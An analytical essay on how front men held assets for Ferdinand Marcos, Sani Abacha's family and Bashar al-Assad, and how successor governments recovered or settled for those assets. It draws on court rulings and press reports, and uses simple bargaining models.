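Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines for twenty years, had fronts sign away their companies in advance, whereas IG Farben kept no paper that tied its Swiss company to it. Marcos left some of the signed papers in his palace when he fled on 25 February 1986. Three days later the new president, Corazon Aquino, created the Presidential Commission on Good Government (PCGG) to recover what Marcos, his relatives and his close associates had taken.

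Some associates surrendered assets or settled. Others said they had never been fronts, and the courts sided with some of them. Marcos's widow, Imelda, then claimed many of the same companies for the family. In 2022 their son, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., became president while the government was still suing his family.

### Deeds with no buyer's name

José Yao Campos, a businessman who controlled United Laboratories, organised companies for Marcos. He described his method in a sworn statement made in Vancouver on 21 March 1986, which a concurring opinion from the Supreme Court of the Philippines (2006) quotes at length.

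Campos chose business associates and company officers as the shareholders on paper. Each signed a deed that either assigned the shares or declared that they were held in trust, with the recipient's or beneficiary's name left blank. Campos delivered the original deeds to Marcos. Marcos also received any share certificates the companies had issued, endorsed in blank by the fronts.

These papers gave Marcos a strong hold over the fronts. He could replace a front without telling him, by writing in a new name. A front who claimed a company as his own would have had to explain why he had signed a deed giving it away. The deeds did not name Marcos, so an outsider who found one could not tell from it who really owned the company.

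After a severe heart attack in late 1979, Campos had his financial consultant, Rolando Gapud, take over managing the companies. The nominal shareholders stayed in place because Gapud had no staff of his own.

### The papers in the palace

When the new government took possession of Malacañang, the presidential palace, in February 1986, it found blank deeds of assignment and share certificates endorsed in blank, which are useful to whoever holds them. In a 1987 case about a shipyard company, the Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted such papers as enough initial evidence for the Presidential Commission on Good Government (PCGG) to freeze or take over a business while the courts decided who owned it. Leaving the name blank gave Marcos little protection once investigators had found the deeds in his palace.

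The PCGG had less success when it tried to use the papers to prove that it now controlled the shares. It held blank certificates from Malacañang for about 3.1% of Eastern Telecommunications and tried to vote those shares, citing the law on negotiable instruments. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the Sandiganbayan, the country's anti-graft court, had held that the commission could not vote them. A blank certificate could help show that Marcos was the hidden owner, but whoever found it did not automatically become a shareholder.

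### Associates who surrendered or settled

Campos gave his statement less than four weeks after Marcos fled. The PCGG granted him and his family immunity on 28 May 1986, according to the Philippine Star's *Compromise deals with Marcoses lawful, says PCGG* (2006). By the end of 1987 he had surrendered companies and nearly 2,000 hectares of land, and the government had transferred about 1,400 of those hectares to the agrarian reform department.

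This looks like the surrender that the simple model predicts when the successor is likely to find the assets and offers good terms. Campos was also ill, and he had always maintained that the companies weren't his. The dissenting justices in a later case thought he had been under enough pressure to do almost anything for a deal. That matters because he was also the main source on what there was to surrender. A front who lists the assets himself can leave some out, or add a rival's property to please the investigators. The majority found him believable, and two other insiders supported much of what he said.

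Other people had claims to some of the property that Campos handed over. In the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *G.R. No. 199031* (2022), the company Ortigas alleged that Marcos had obtained some of its land on a pretext, through companies that Campos headed. A businessman named Ilusorio gave up his claims to three houses that Campos had turned over, in a settlement recorded in the same court's *499 Phil. 138*. When a front surrenders property to the principal's successor, this may therefore not help the person the principal took it from.

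Roberto Benedicto, another associate, settled with the state by ceding 51% of the shares that he and his companies held in Eastern Telecommunications. By the PCGG's figures, the ceded shares were 12.8% of the company, so he and his companies would have kept about 12%. The PCGG had frozen his group's shares on 14 March 1986, so he was bargaining over assets the state had already found.

The state also accused Cesar Zalamea of holding shares in the Bulletin, a newspaper, as a front for the Marcoses. The state later dropped him from the suit because he had signed a deed of assignment in October 1987, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines.

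### Prime Holdings and the telephone shares

In the dispute over Prime Holdings, a blank deed served as evidence even though nobody could produce it. Prime Holdings owned 46% of PTIC, an investment company that was the largest shareholder in the Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company, with about 28%.

Campos's son and four of Campos's associates, including Gapud, registered Prime Holdings in October 1977 with 50,000 pesos of paid-in capital. In May 1978, PTIC's president, Ramon Cojuangco, and another shareholder transferred 111,415 PTIC shares to Prime Holdings. In 1981 and 1983, the five founders transferred their shares in Prime Holdings to Cojuangco, his family members and another PTIC director. Cojuangco died in 1984, so his family owned Prime Holdings on paper when Marcos lost power two years later.

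All the main parties agreed that Prime Holdings had been secretly owned. The state said the hidden owner was Ferdinand Marcos, and so did Imelda Marcos, who wanted the shares for her family. According to the judgment, reprinted as *Yuchengco v. Sandiganbayan, G.R. No. 149802* (2012), the Cojuangcos replied that they were the hidden owners.

The Sandiganbayan rejected the state's claim in 2002, noting that almost all of its documents were photocopies. In January 2006 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to four. The majority relied on Campos, Gapud, and the corporate secretary, Francisco de Guzman, who had all helped to set up or run the company. The state had not produced the blank deeds, but the majority held that it did not need to, because the people who had arranged and signed them could testify about them.

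Gapud testified that Campos had delivered the blank deed for Gapud's shares to Marcos. He also testified that he received no money for transferring those shares to Cojuangco in 1981, only release from his duties as a nominee and from the unpaid part of the share price. A real owner would hardly have given away a fifth of a company that held nearly half of PTIC.

The best argument that Marcos did not control Prime Holdings came from the testimony of the state's own witness, De Guzman. He said that the original deeds had stayed in the company's files, kept by trusted lawyers at United Laboratories, and that the files had gone to Cojuangco's representative in 1982. Justice Sandoval-Gutierrez stressed this testimony in her dissent in *Alfonso T. Yuchengco and Y Realty Corporation vs. The Honorable Sandiganbayan* (2006). She argued that if Marcos never had the deeds, he could not have controlled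 the company. Campos had also testified that he had never discussed the ownership of Prime Holdings with Marcos. The majority, in an opinion by Carpio Morales, thought Campos had misunderstood the question, which came at the end of a long series about PTIC.

The point about the files is serious, since a blank deed gives control only to the person who has it. But it mainly concerns who controlled the company after 1982. It doesn't explain why Campos's people founded Prime Holdings in 1977, or why Cojuangco would have transferred valuable shares to it if he already owned both the shares and the company.

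The Cojuangco family's own records also count against it. After Ramon Cojuangco's death, his estate declared the 76,779 PTIC shares he held in his own name but left out his shares in Prime Holdings. One would expect this if he regarded the PTIC shares as his and the Prime Holdings shares as someone else's, although people also leave assets out of estates to avoid tax.

The majority held that the state could take the shares whether Cojuangco was Marcos's front or had become their owner with Marcos's consent, and it did not decide between the two. The Zurich judges had taken a similar approach to Novum. The Cojuangcos kept about 98,000 PTIC shares registered in their own names. In December 2006 the Sandiganbayan ordered the Prime Holdings block transferred to the state, and Philippine Star's *Govt to get P29-B PTIC shares* (2006) put its value at 29 billion pesos, or nearly $600 million. Most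 of this recovery depended on the account of a front who had changed sides twenty years earlier.

### Eduardo Cojuangco and San Miguel

Eduardo Cojuangco left the country with Marcos in February 1986. Three years earlier, he had gained great influence over San Miguel, the largest food and drink company in the Philippines. The state later tried to claim two separate blocks of the company's shares.

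The larger block was 33.1 million shares, which 14 holding companies had bought for six coconut-oil companies with money from a levy on the country's coconut farmers. About a month after Marcos fled, the coconut companies agreed to sell the block to Andres Soriano III's group for 3.3 billion pesos, and the group paid a first instalment of 500 million. The courts eventually awarded the block to the state. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the state was still asking for another 25.45 million shares after a September 2012 ruling, because San Miguel had taken those over under a 1990 compromise.

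Cojuangco won the smaller block of 16.3 million shares, about 20% of San Miguel when he acquired it. According to the state's case, as described in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *663 Phil. 212*, companies connected with Cojuangco held the shares, and lawyers from a Manila firm were those companies' shareholders on paper. The state alleged that one lawyer had signed three declarations of trust with the new owner's name left blank, as Campos's associates had done.

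The state lost in 2011 because it could not prove that the shares were "ill-gotten", the legal term for wealth it could reclaim. It had to show that the assets came from the government's own resources and that Marcos, his family or his close associates had taken them illegally. The judges found no adequate proof that levy money had paid for this block. At a hearing in 2000, the Sandiganbayan had formed a very clear impression that the state did not know what its documents were or whether it had them. The PCGG had also broken its own rules, which required two commissioners to approve a freeze. Seven of the orders against Cojuangco's assets had only one commissioner's signature, so the courts threw them out.

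Inquirer News' *Cojuangco upheld on SMC* (2011) reports that the court declared the block the "exclusive property" of Cojuangco and his companies. Justice Carpio Morales dissented, calling the argument that Cojuangco was not close to Marcos "the biggest joke to hit the century", according to Inquirer News' *‘Biggest joke of century’*. Cojuangco's lawyer answered that a business associate, legally, had to have joined Marcos in acquiring the disputed assets, and that Marcos had nothing to do with these.

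The lawyer's point affects who counts as a front, because a dictator's close ally may not hold any assets for him. The state's complaint mostly accused Cojuangco of enriching himself with the farmers' money, which would make him a thief or a dishonest trustee but not necessarily Marcos's front.

If the block was Cojuangco's, the lawyers were his fronts, and they behaved well. While he was abroad and the state was seizing his assets, they told the court that they were only nominees and claimed nothing for themselves. But they had a professional reputation to protect and a client who was still alive. IPS News reports that Cojuangco came back and became chairman of San Miguel again after Joseph Estrada won the presidency in 1998.

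### Lucio Tan

Lucio Tan controlled the cigarette maker Fortune Tobacco, Asia Brewery, Allied Bank and other companies. The state alleged that he had given Marcos a large hidden interest in his businesses in exchange for favours. Gapud said in an affidavit that Marcos was to own 60% of Shareholdings Inc., which held shares in several of Tan's companies. If that is true, Tan was partly a front for Marcos and partly a real owner.

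The state sued in 1987, but the trial did not start until 2006. The Sandiganbayan dismissed the case in 2012. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in October 2023, when Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was president.

The case failed largely because of how the state presented its evidence. Gapud had answered questions at the Philippine consulate in Hong Kong for the Prime Holdings case, but in the case against Tan the state had only Gapud's affidavit, which the judges treated as hearsay because nobody could cross-examine him. Most of the documents on the main companies were again photocopies. In 2009, 22 years after filing the complaint, the state's lawyers were still waiting for exhibits from the PCGG's previous counsel, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Republic of the Philippines vs. Honorable Sandiganbayan* (2023).

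The Sandiganbayan did not accept that Tan had received favours from Marcos, or that such favours, even if proven, would have made the state the owner of his shares. Tan won, but the state's failure to prove its case is weaker evidence in his favour than a finding that Gapud's story was false.

### How the cases ended

The outcomes depended heavily on whether an insider testified and whether the state had looked after its evidence.

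| Associate | What the state said he held | What he or his family did | Who won the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| José Campos | Companies and nearly 2,000 hectares of land | Surrendered from 1986, with immunity | The state |
| Roberto Benedicto | About a quarter of Eastern Telecommunications | Settled and ceded 51% of his stake | The state and Benedicto |
| Ramon Cojuangco | Nearly half of PTIC, through Prime Holdings | Family claimed it as its own | The state, in 2006 |
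| Eduardo Cojuangco | About 20% of San Miguel | Claimed it as his own | Cojuangco, in 2011 |
| Eduardo Cojuangco | San Miguel shares bought with coconut-levy money | Lost in court | The state |
| Lucio Tan | Shares in tobacco, beer and banking companies | Denied the state's claims | Tan, in 2023 |

There is no record of any of these associates returning a major asset to the Marcos family after 1986. This is weak evidence of disloyalty, because anyone who returned one would have kept it secret.

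### Imelda Marcos claims the companies

For more than a decade Imelda Marcos denied that she and her husband had plundered the country, according to *Manila leader ally of poor now courts* (2010), a reposted press report. In late 1998 she contacted the Philippine Daily Inquirer, a newspaper founded to oppose her husband's dictatorship, and gave its reporters free access to a large number of documents. The front-page series that followed began on 5 December with her plan to sue her husband's former associates for 500 billion pesos, according to Kasama (1999), a solidarity group's newsletter.

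Imelda Marcos said, "We practically own everything in the Philippines," in an interview quoted in Manila Mail's *Postscript* (1998). Her list included electricity, telecommunications, banking, beer, tobacco, newspapers and an airline. She valued the family's secret shares at between $12.5 billion and $25 billion.

Imelda Marcos said that her husband had given her money to invest in Tan's companies, and that Tan held between 60% and 100% of their shares for him (Herrera, 1998, *Imelda*). The 60% figure matches Gapud's affidavit, but the two accounts may not be independent, since Gapud had worked for the family and his story was already old. She also had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

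The timing was probably deliberate. Estrada had taken office that June and was friendly to both men. Eduardo Cojuangco was back at San Miguel, and the government planned to settle tax cases against Tan worth 25.6 billion pesos. The associates were recovering their fortunes under a president who owed more to them than to the Marcos family. Newspapers had also reported in 1997 that the PCGG and the Marcos heirs had agreed to divide some disputed assets, so Imelda Marcos may have hoped for a share of any assets she helped the state win.

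### Why the family could not simply sue

Someone whose trustee refuses to return property normally has to prove only that the trust existed, but the Marcos family would also have had to explain where the money came from. Philippine law lets the state take assets that are clearly out of proportion to an official's lawful income, and a president's salary could not have paid for large parts of the country's telephone, beer and banking industries. Evidence that a front held a company for Marcos therefore helped the state at least as much as it helped his family.

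Imelda Marcos told the Sandiganbayan that all five founders of Prime Holdings had been trustees for her family, and that the Cojuangcos could not lawfully have acquired their shares. The Supreme Court noted that her account agreed with the state's. The state won the shares, and her family received nothing.

In the Tan case, Imelda Marcos asked to add a claim against Tan in November 2001, six years after her original answer to the lawsuit. The Sandiganbayan refused because her claim involved different transactions from the state's, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2003. The state later tried to use her statements as an admission that Ferdinand Marcos had owned part of the companies. This failed because she had said the shares belonged to her family, not the government. The courts also dismissed testimony by her son, the future president, as hearsay.

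IG Farben's liquidators had faced a similar problem with Interhandel, but they could wait until the Americans had settled. The Marcos family could not wait in the same way, because the Philippine state kept suing for decades.

A principal in this position may still be able to threaten the front privately. Suppose a front holds shares worth 100, and the state has a 20% chance of taking them without the family's testimony but a 60% chance with it. The testimony would raise the front's expected loss by 40, so the front might pay the family up to that much to stay silent. This works only if the family has evidence that a court would accept. The Tan case suggests that the Marcoses had less of it than their public claims implied, perhaps because the arrangements had been made by Marcos, who was dead, and a few advisers.

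### What the commission has recovered

Orcullo (2026), in *How PCGG bungled Marcos assets cases*, reports that the commission has recovered more than 170 billion pesos. That is very roughly $3 billion at recent exchange rates, although the state received some of it when a peso was worth much more. This press figure covers assets held in many different ways, so it does not show how much came from fronts.

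The largest single cash recovery was $658 million from Swiss bank deposits, which the Supreme Court awarded to the state in 2003. Marcos had held such deposits through foundations, not through friends in Manila. Manila Bulletin's *Sandiganbayan dismisses remaining claims in Marcos forfeiture case* (2026) lists three other awards in the same case: $17 million from the sale of paintings, a foreign fund called Arelma worth about $3.4 million in 1983, and a jewellery collection worth at most about $153,000 in 1991. The Manila Times' *Anti-graft court ends civil case against Marcoses* (2026) puts the total value of the assets named in the case, including property held by associates, at $5 billion.

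The commission also lost many cases, often after decades. *Marcoses, cronies win P102-B court case* (Marcelo, 2019) reports that in 2019 the Sandiganbayan dismissed a claim for 102 billion pesos in damages, saying that the state had "miserably failed" to produce evidence. Courts dismissed other cases because they had taken too long. *Sandiganbayan settles all issues raised in 1987 civil forfeiture case* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) describes one such case, over a Pepsi bottling business, which the Supreme Court dismissed against Eduardo Cojuangco in 2021 and the Sandiganbayan dismissed against the Marcoses in 2024. In June 2025 the Sandiganbayan settled the last issues, with the heirs of two other defendants.

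### The family back in power

The most important dismissal under Ferdinand Marcos Jr. came on 2 June 2026, in the forfeiture case that had produced the Swiss award. The Sandiganbayan had asked the PCGG in 2025 whether it had evidence on the remaining properties. The commission tried to postpone the matter, citing pending appeals, but the court refused in December. On 12 May 2026 the commission said it would present no more evidence.

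On the same day, the president and his mother filed their own memorandum as respondents, according to The Manila Times. The PCGG exists to help the president recover the Marcos family's wealth, so he was now in effect on both sides of the case. The remaining claims covered company shares and money in American, Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Cayman Islands banks, according to GMA News' *Sandiganbayan dismisses remaining asset claims in forfeiture case vs Marcos family* (2026).

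The commission said it had already recovered most of these properties through other lawsuits. Critics did not believe it. Bulatlat quotes a campaigner who said Marcos Jr. had sought the presidency to regain his family's wealth. Marcos Jr. does have a conflict of interest, and the critics may be right, but the state was also losing these cases long before he took office. The commission had failed to organise its exhibits for 35 years, and it might have given up under another president too.

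A week later, on 10 June 2026, the Supreme Court acquitted Imelda Marcos of seven counts of graft over her alleged interests in Swiss foundations, reversing a 2018 conviction. The court published the decision in September. It concluded that the prosecution had not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, according to Sarabia (2026), *Supreme Court reverses Imelda Marcos’ graft conviction, acquits her in 7 cases*. The state had won the Swiss deposits in a civil case, so the acquittal does not by itself require the state to return them. The president welcomed the decision, according to Escudero (2026), *Pangulong Marcos masaya na acquitted ang inang si Imelda*.

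In 1986 a front could reasonably have disregarded the possibility that a Marcos would govern again. Even a front who knew that the family would return 36 years later had little reason to stay loyal. If he discounted the future at 5% a year, a penalty of 100 in 2022 would have counted as only about 17 in 1986, and he could expect to be dead by 2022. Eduardo Cojuangco, for example, died before the 2025 ruling on the Pepsi case. A front who cared about his children's business might have been more cautious, because the family would hold his disloyalty against them after they inherited the shares.

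Now that the family is back in power, it can again reward and punish fronts who kept assets, because the president has influence over taxes, licences and government contracts. But a government that stops pursuing the family's hidden wealth also stops pursuing whoever holds it. The case that the PCGG abandoned in 2026 included property it had once attributed to Marcos's associates, and those associates or their heirs are now safer from the state.

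The family still can't easily demand the assets in public, because the president would be claiming wealth that his parents were accused of stealing. A private arrangement would suit both sides better. The front could pay the family something, keep the rest, and count on the government not to pursue the matter. It is not publicly known whether any associate has made such a deal since 2022.

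## Abubakar Bagudu and the Abacha money

Abubakar Bagudu helped run the foreign accounts of the family of Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler from 1993 until his death in 1998. In 2003 Bagudu returned about $163 million to Nigeria, which dropped its claims against him and gave up any interest in his family's trusts. He later became a senator, a state governor and the federal budget minister.

Bagudu has told Daily Trust that he did nothing wrong. The fullest account of the money is the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. All Assets Held in Account Number 80020796* (2013), a complaint asking an American court to confiscate the assets. It gives only one side's allegations, and the part about Bagudu's trusts had not come to trial by January 2024.

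### How the money left Nigeria

According to the complaint, Abacha's national security adviser, Ismaila Gwarzo, wrote him short letters asking for money to deal with vague emergencies. Abacha signed more than sixty of these letters, and the central bank paid out over $2 billion, much of it in cash. Bank staff usually delivered the cash to Gwarzo's house, where he repacked it for Abacha. More than $700 million then went to Abacha's son Mohammed in bags and boxes. Mohammed gave it to Bagudu, who paid it into two Nigerian commercial banks and had them wire it abroad.

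Another scheme used an old debt that Nigeria owed a Russian company for an unfinished steelworks and had stopped paying. In 1996 the Russian company sold about 1.6 billion German marks of this debt to an intermediary for 350 million marks. The intermediary sold it the same day for 486 million marks to Mecosta, a company that the complaint says belonged to Bagudu and Mohammed Abacha. Mecosta sold it to Nigeria for 972 million marks, and the two men made about $282 million.

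They put much of the money into Nigerian government bonds whose interest the US Treasury guaranteed. They bought bonds with a face value of $572 million, using bank loans as well as their own deposits. By 1997 Nigeria was paying more than $15 million in interest every six months on the largest holding, so it was in effect borrowing back its own stolen money.

### What Bagudu controlled when Abacha died

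Bagudu could sign for the main companies that held the money, and Mohammed Abacha could also sign for many of the accounts. This makes Bagudu hard to classify. He arranged the transfers and held assets for the Abachas, as a front does, but the complaint also treats him as a part-owner. It cites no document dividing the money between him and the family.

One holding was more clearly Bagudu's. In September 1997, more than eight months before Abacha died, a Guernsey company set up the Ridley Trust at Bagudu's request, with Bagudu as its main beneficiary. In November 1998 he moved $90 million of the bonds from Mecosta to a company that the trust owned. The transfer may have been a share that he and Mohammed had agreed on, since the trust predated Abacha's death and the two men went on selling bonds together until 2006. Bagudu may instead have taken the bonds for himself because Abacha was dead.

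The table shows what became of all $572 million of the bonds, including those he moved to the trust's company:

| Face value | Where the bonds went | What became of the money |
|---|---|---|
| $325 million | Doraville, a company with an account in Jersey | Bagudu returned $163.7 million in 2003, and the United States later confiscated the rest |
| $90 million | The Ridley Trust | Passed to the Bagudu family's trusts, and later frozen |
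| $82 million | A company account in Paris | The United States was still trying to collect it in 2020 |
| $75 million | Sold in 1999 | Helped to repay a bank loan |

The Doraville account received about $137 million from the debt scheme in April 1998. After Abacha's death, his family voluntarily sent Nigeria all but $1,000 of the balance. Bagudu and Mohammed Abacha then refilled the account with bonds.

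### The settlement of 2003

In May 2003 American authorities arrested Bagudu in Houston on an extradition request from Jersey. Under an agreement with Nigeria and Jersey, he transferred $163,719,820 from the Doraville account to Nigeria, and Jersey withdrew its request. According to the complaint, he was to return to Nigeria for possible prosecution. But BloombergQuint's *U.K. Toes U.S. Line to Block Looted Funds for Nigeria Governor* reports that Nigeria dropped all its civil and criminal claims, and that Bagudu settled "without admitting to wrongdoing".

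Bagudu described the payment as his half of Doraville's assets. The figure fits, since half of $325 million is $162.5 million. The other half, presumably Mohammed Abacha's, stayed in the account. Bagudu could sign for the account and might have used that money as well to buy his freedom, so leaving it could be read as loyalty to the dead ruler's family. But Jersey was already investigating, and he may not have been able to move the family's half without Mohammed.

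In the settlement, Nigeria renounced any interest in the assets of Bagudu's own trust, so he gave up his share of an account that investigators knew about and kept the trust that named him as beneficiary. Nigeria's negotiators may have accepted this to recover money quickly, or they may have signed without knowing how much the trust held. American investigators say they did not identify the specific assets until February 2012.

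### A release that bound only Nigeria

The trust's bonds became ordinary investment portfolios, managed in London and held through two Singapore companies called Blue Holding. The companies belonged to family trusts, one of which paid Bagudu's brother Ibrahim $100,000 a year.

When Nigeria tried to recover Abacha money through the United States in 2012, Bagudu, by then a senator, sued the country in Britain for breaking the 2003 settlement. He won damages by default, according to TheCable's *How FG agreed to pay APC governor $110m in Abacha Loot settlement*. The release therefore protected him from Nigeria's claims and also made it costly for Nigeria to help anyone else pursue the same money.

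In November 2013 the United States went ahead on its own and sought to confiscate more than $625 million, including the four Blue Holding portfolios. A British court froze the portfolios while the case continued. Eight of Bagudu's relatives, five of them children, claimed an interest in the portfolios. Nobody had accused the relatives of a crime. They argued that Nigeria had settled the whole matter in 2003 and that an American court should respect its decision.

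A judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument in 2015, in *United States v. All Assets Held in Account Number 80020796*. A foreign government's settlement did not prevent the American government from enforcing its own money-laundering laws. The other twelve assets in the case, including the Doraville account, had already gone to the United States by default.

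The relatives also argued that the complaint gave no facts showing that the debt sale was fraudulent. This argument has some merit, because traders often buy unpaid government debt cheaply and resell it at a profit. But the complaint alleges that Nigeria's finance minister agreed to buy the debt more than four months before Mecosta owned it, and that Mecosta paid for it with money Nigeria had put into escrow. The judge found these allegations detailed enough for the case to continue, without deciding whether they were true.

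### The agreement to divide the portfolios

In 2015 Bagudu became governor of Kebbi, a state in north-western Nigeria. He belonged to President Muhammadu Buhari's party. In October 2018 he and Buhari's government made a new agreement about the frozen portfolios, which were worth €141 million by 2020.

A later ruling by the same American judge, *United States of America v. All Assets Held in Account Number 80020796* (Bates, 2020), set out the terms. Nigeria would become the legal owner of the portfolios and would ask the British court to unfreeze them. If the court agreed, the family's trustee would hand them over, and Nigeria would pay €98.5 million to an account the trustee chose. Nigeria would keep about 30% and Bagudu's side would get 70%. Either Nigeria or Bagudu could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

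Bagudu had little reason to give away €42.5 million of assets that Nigeria had already renounced, unless he got something in return. Bates read the agreement as a bargain for Nigeria's help in lifting the freeze. A court would also be more sympathetic to a government asking for the release of its own property than to the family of a man accused of stealing it.

Nigeria's side of the bargain is harder to defend. The Americans had been confiscating Abacha money to return it, so a win for them would probably have brought Nigeria much more than 30%. But Nigeria had signed away its own claim and owed Bagudu damages, which the €98.5 million would also settle. Buhari's government said that the 2003 settlement prevented it from helping the Americans. According to TheWill, Abubakar Malami, the attorney-general, maintained that the Bagudu family's assets were separate from the Abacha money Nigeria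 was recovering.

Critics saw the agreement as a favour to a political ally. Transparency International objected in *A $100 million question for Nigeria’s asset recovery efforts* (2020) that the money would go to a prominent politician who had helped to launder Abacha's loot. Both explanations may be right. The old settlement gave Nigeria a real legal problem, and Bagudu's position in the ruling party gave Nigerian officials a reason not to try very hard to solve it.

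The US Department of Justice and Britain's National Crime Agency opposed the plan, and the portfolios stayed frozen. In March 2020, the American government and Ibrahim Bagudu began discussing a separate settlement.

### Where the dispute stands

Peoples Gazette's *U.S. finalises Abacha loot lawsuit with Atiku Bagudu* (2024) describes the last known stage of these talks. In January 2024 the two sides told the court that they had agreed on a settlement, which would also end two related cases in Britain. The judge gave them until 8 March to finish the papers. Bagudu was by then minister of budget and national planning under Buhari's successor, Bola Tinubu.

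Emmanuel Ogebe, a Nigerian lawyer in the United States who was not a party to the case, estimated that Bagudu and his family would receive at least $30 million. The American government valued the trusts at more than $177 million in 2020. By his estimate, the family would keep about a sixth of that, compared with 70% under the 2018 agreement. Neither government appears to have announced the final terms since, and it is not publicly known who now has the money.

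Bagudu did not answer Peoples Gazette's questions about the settlement, but he had previously said that only members of his family were involved in the American case. Ibrahim Bagudu said he was defending money that his brother had put in trust for the family. These statements do not explain where the money originally came from. The American government pointed out that a beneficiary can be innocent and still lose a trust that someone else funded with stolen money.

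### Bagudu's share and the Abacha family's

The Abacha family did worse than Bagudu from the assets in the American case. It had no release covering its half of Doraville, and nobody successfully defended the account in court. In 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that it was returning to Nigeria more than $311.7 million it had confiscated in Jersey, most of which must have come from Doraville. By November 2022 the total returned was about $332.4 million, according to the department's *United States Repatriates Over $20 Million in Assets Stolen*.

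Adding the $163.7 million Bagudu returned in 2003 to the later value of the trusts puts his share at roughly $320–340 million. Under the 2018 agreement, he and his relatives would have kept about a third of this. If they received only $30 million from the American settlement, they kept less than a tenth.

The comparison covers only the assets that investigators found. Estimates of what Abacha stole go up to $5 billion, and there is no reliable public figure for what his family still has. The family may well have kept more than Bagudu did, in places nobody has traced.

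### Why a successor pays a front to surrender

Nigeria could show that money had left its central bank, but to recover the money abroad, the government had to trace it through companies and banks in several countries. Bagudu had arranged many of those transfers himself. A successor government in this position can spend years in court and perhaps lose, or offer the front a share. The Philippine government had made similar bargains with José Campos, who got immunity, and Roberto Benedicto, who kept nearly half of his stake in a telephone company.

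A release is also valuable in itself to the front, because banks may refuse money of doubtful origin and buyers may avoid an asset that a government could still claim. Goldman Sachs closed Bagudu's and Mohammed Abacha's accounts in Zurich over concerns about the source of the money, and a bank in Geneva later did the same. A front who reaches a settlement can invest openly, leave the money to his children and show a release signed by a government if anyone questions the money.

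In the simple model, a front with assets worth 100 and a one-in-five chance of losing them in court would surrender no more than 20. If he values suspect money at only three-quarters of its face value because he can't use it freely, keeping the assets and risking court is worth 60 to him, and he would give up as much as 40 for clean title to the rest. The successor would get only 20 on average from going to court, so any payment between 20 and 40 leaves both sides better off. The threat of prison, which Bagudu faced in Houston, would raise the most a front would give up.

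This assumes that the successor knows how much the front has. If the front holds 250 and the successor knows about only 150, the front can surrender the 150, ask for a general release, and keep the other 100 with clean title. The successor may think it has done extremely well. A safer settlement would require the front to list all his assets and would cancel the release if he left any out.

The successor government also remains bound by the deal if better evidence emerges later. By 2013 American investigators could trace the bonds from the central bank to the Blue Holding portfolios, but Nigeria had given up its right to use what they found. The deal also protected Bagudu's title only against Nigeria's claims. A front whose assets have passed through New York, London and Jersey needs a release from every government that could claim them, and each can demand its own share.

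## Front men of Assad and Maduro since 2024

Abubakar Bagudu settled with Nigeria almost five years after Sani Abacha's death, but Syria's new rulers were questioning Bashar al-Assad's businessmen within weeks of his flight to Moscow in December 2024. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and by May the Venezuelan government had deported the businessman whom US officials called Maduro's "bag man".

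The simple model predicts that a front whose assets are within the successor's reach will surrender them quickly, because the successor will probably get them anyway, while a front with assets abroad can wait, bargain or keep them. These cases can test that prediction. The Syrian evidence is detailed, but much of it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to one news agency, Reuters.

### How Assad's circle held companies

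The fullest account is by Reuters reporters Azhari and Dalatey (2025) in *Syria is secretly reshaping its economy. The president's brother is in charge*, which draws on more than 100 interviews as well as emails, minutes and company records. They report that tycoons controlled whole industries under Assad and paid kickbacks to him and his inner circle. Separately, Assad's economic chief, Yasar Ibrahim, ran a business empire for the palace that insiders called The Group. By 2020 it had more than 100 companies, some of them shells. A former financial director valued its core businesses at up to $900 million.

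Assad also forced tycoons to accept The Group as a partner, which makes it hard to tell fronts from owners. Mohammad Hamsho, whose companies' products ranged from cables to television dramas, had lost part of his steel plant to The Group. Since 2011, the US Treasury had described him as both a front for Assad's brother Maher and his close partner. Hamsho denies any wrongdoing.

The most powerful tycoon had been Assad's cousin Rami Makhlouf. The law and policy journal Just Security repeats an estimate that he controlled 60% of Syria's pre-war economy, though such a share would be hard to measure. He had a near-monopoly in telecoms, and the authorities arrested a member of parliament who looked into how he got it. Primavera writes in a study for the Moshe Dayan Center that the opposition saw Makhlouf, Assad and Maher as the three men responsible for the country's ruin.

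In 2020 Assad moved to take direct control of his cousin Makhlouf's business empire, according to Brookings' *Networked authoritarianism and economic resilience in Syria*, and Makhlouf's phone company, Syriatel, ended up in The Group. Makhlouf had legal title, great wealth and a family tie to the president, but Assad controlled the courts and the security services. A principal in power can recover assets from a front without a trust declaration, but by 2025 Assad had lost that ability.

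Gathering so many assets under one manager later helped Assad's enemies. A 2021 presentation prepared for his inner circle set out The Group's companies by sector. The new government obtained it, replaced its old flag with the new one, and used it as a guide to what to take over.

### The committee's offer

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Assad, brought a small economic committee from its stronghold in Idlib. The committee first worked from the Four Seasons hotel in Damascus, which belonged to Samer Foz, one of the tycoons it wanted to talk to. The committee's leader used the name Abu Mariam and carried a pistol. One businessman recalled that he "just kept looking at the gun" when asked how much money he made.

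Azhari and Dalatey identified Abu Mariam as Abraham Succarieh, an Australian under sanctions at home for alleged terrorism financing. They reported that Hazem al-Sharaa, the new president's brother, oversaw the committee.

A committee member said it had decided against going to court because many of Assad's judges were still in their posts, the businessmen knew how to work the system, and complex financial crimes are difficult to prove. The Philippine government's decades of lost cases suggest that the fear of losing in court was reasonable. The committee also rejected outright seizure, which might have scared off investors. Instead, it offered deals that would let tycoons return to work in Syria after giving up most of their assets.

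By July 2025, according to Azhari and Dalatey, three large deals were in place:

| Businessman | What he reportedly gave up | What he reportedly kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samer Foz | About 80% of his commercial assets, worth $800 million to $1 billion | The remaining 20% or so | One unnamed person |
| Mohammad Hamsho | About 80% of his commercial assets, worth more than $640 million | About $150 million, plus his relatives' companies | Three unnamed people |
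| Issam Shammout | 45% of his airline, $50 million and two aircraft | His car dealership and, presumably, the rest of the airline | A company document for the 45%, unnamed aviation sources for the rest |

Reuters put the total at more than $1.6 billion, including at least $1.5 billion from three businessmen. It did not name them in that sentence, but judging by the amounts, they appear to be the men in the table. If so, the only source for more than half of the $1.5 billion is one person's account of the Foz deal.

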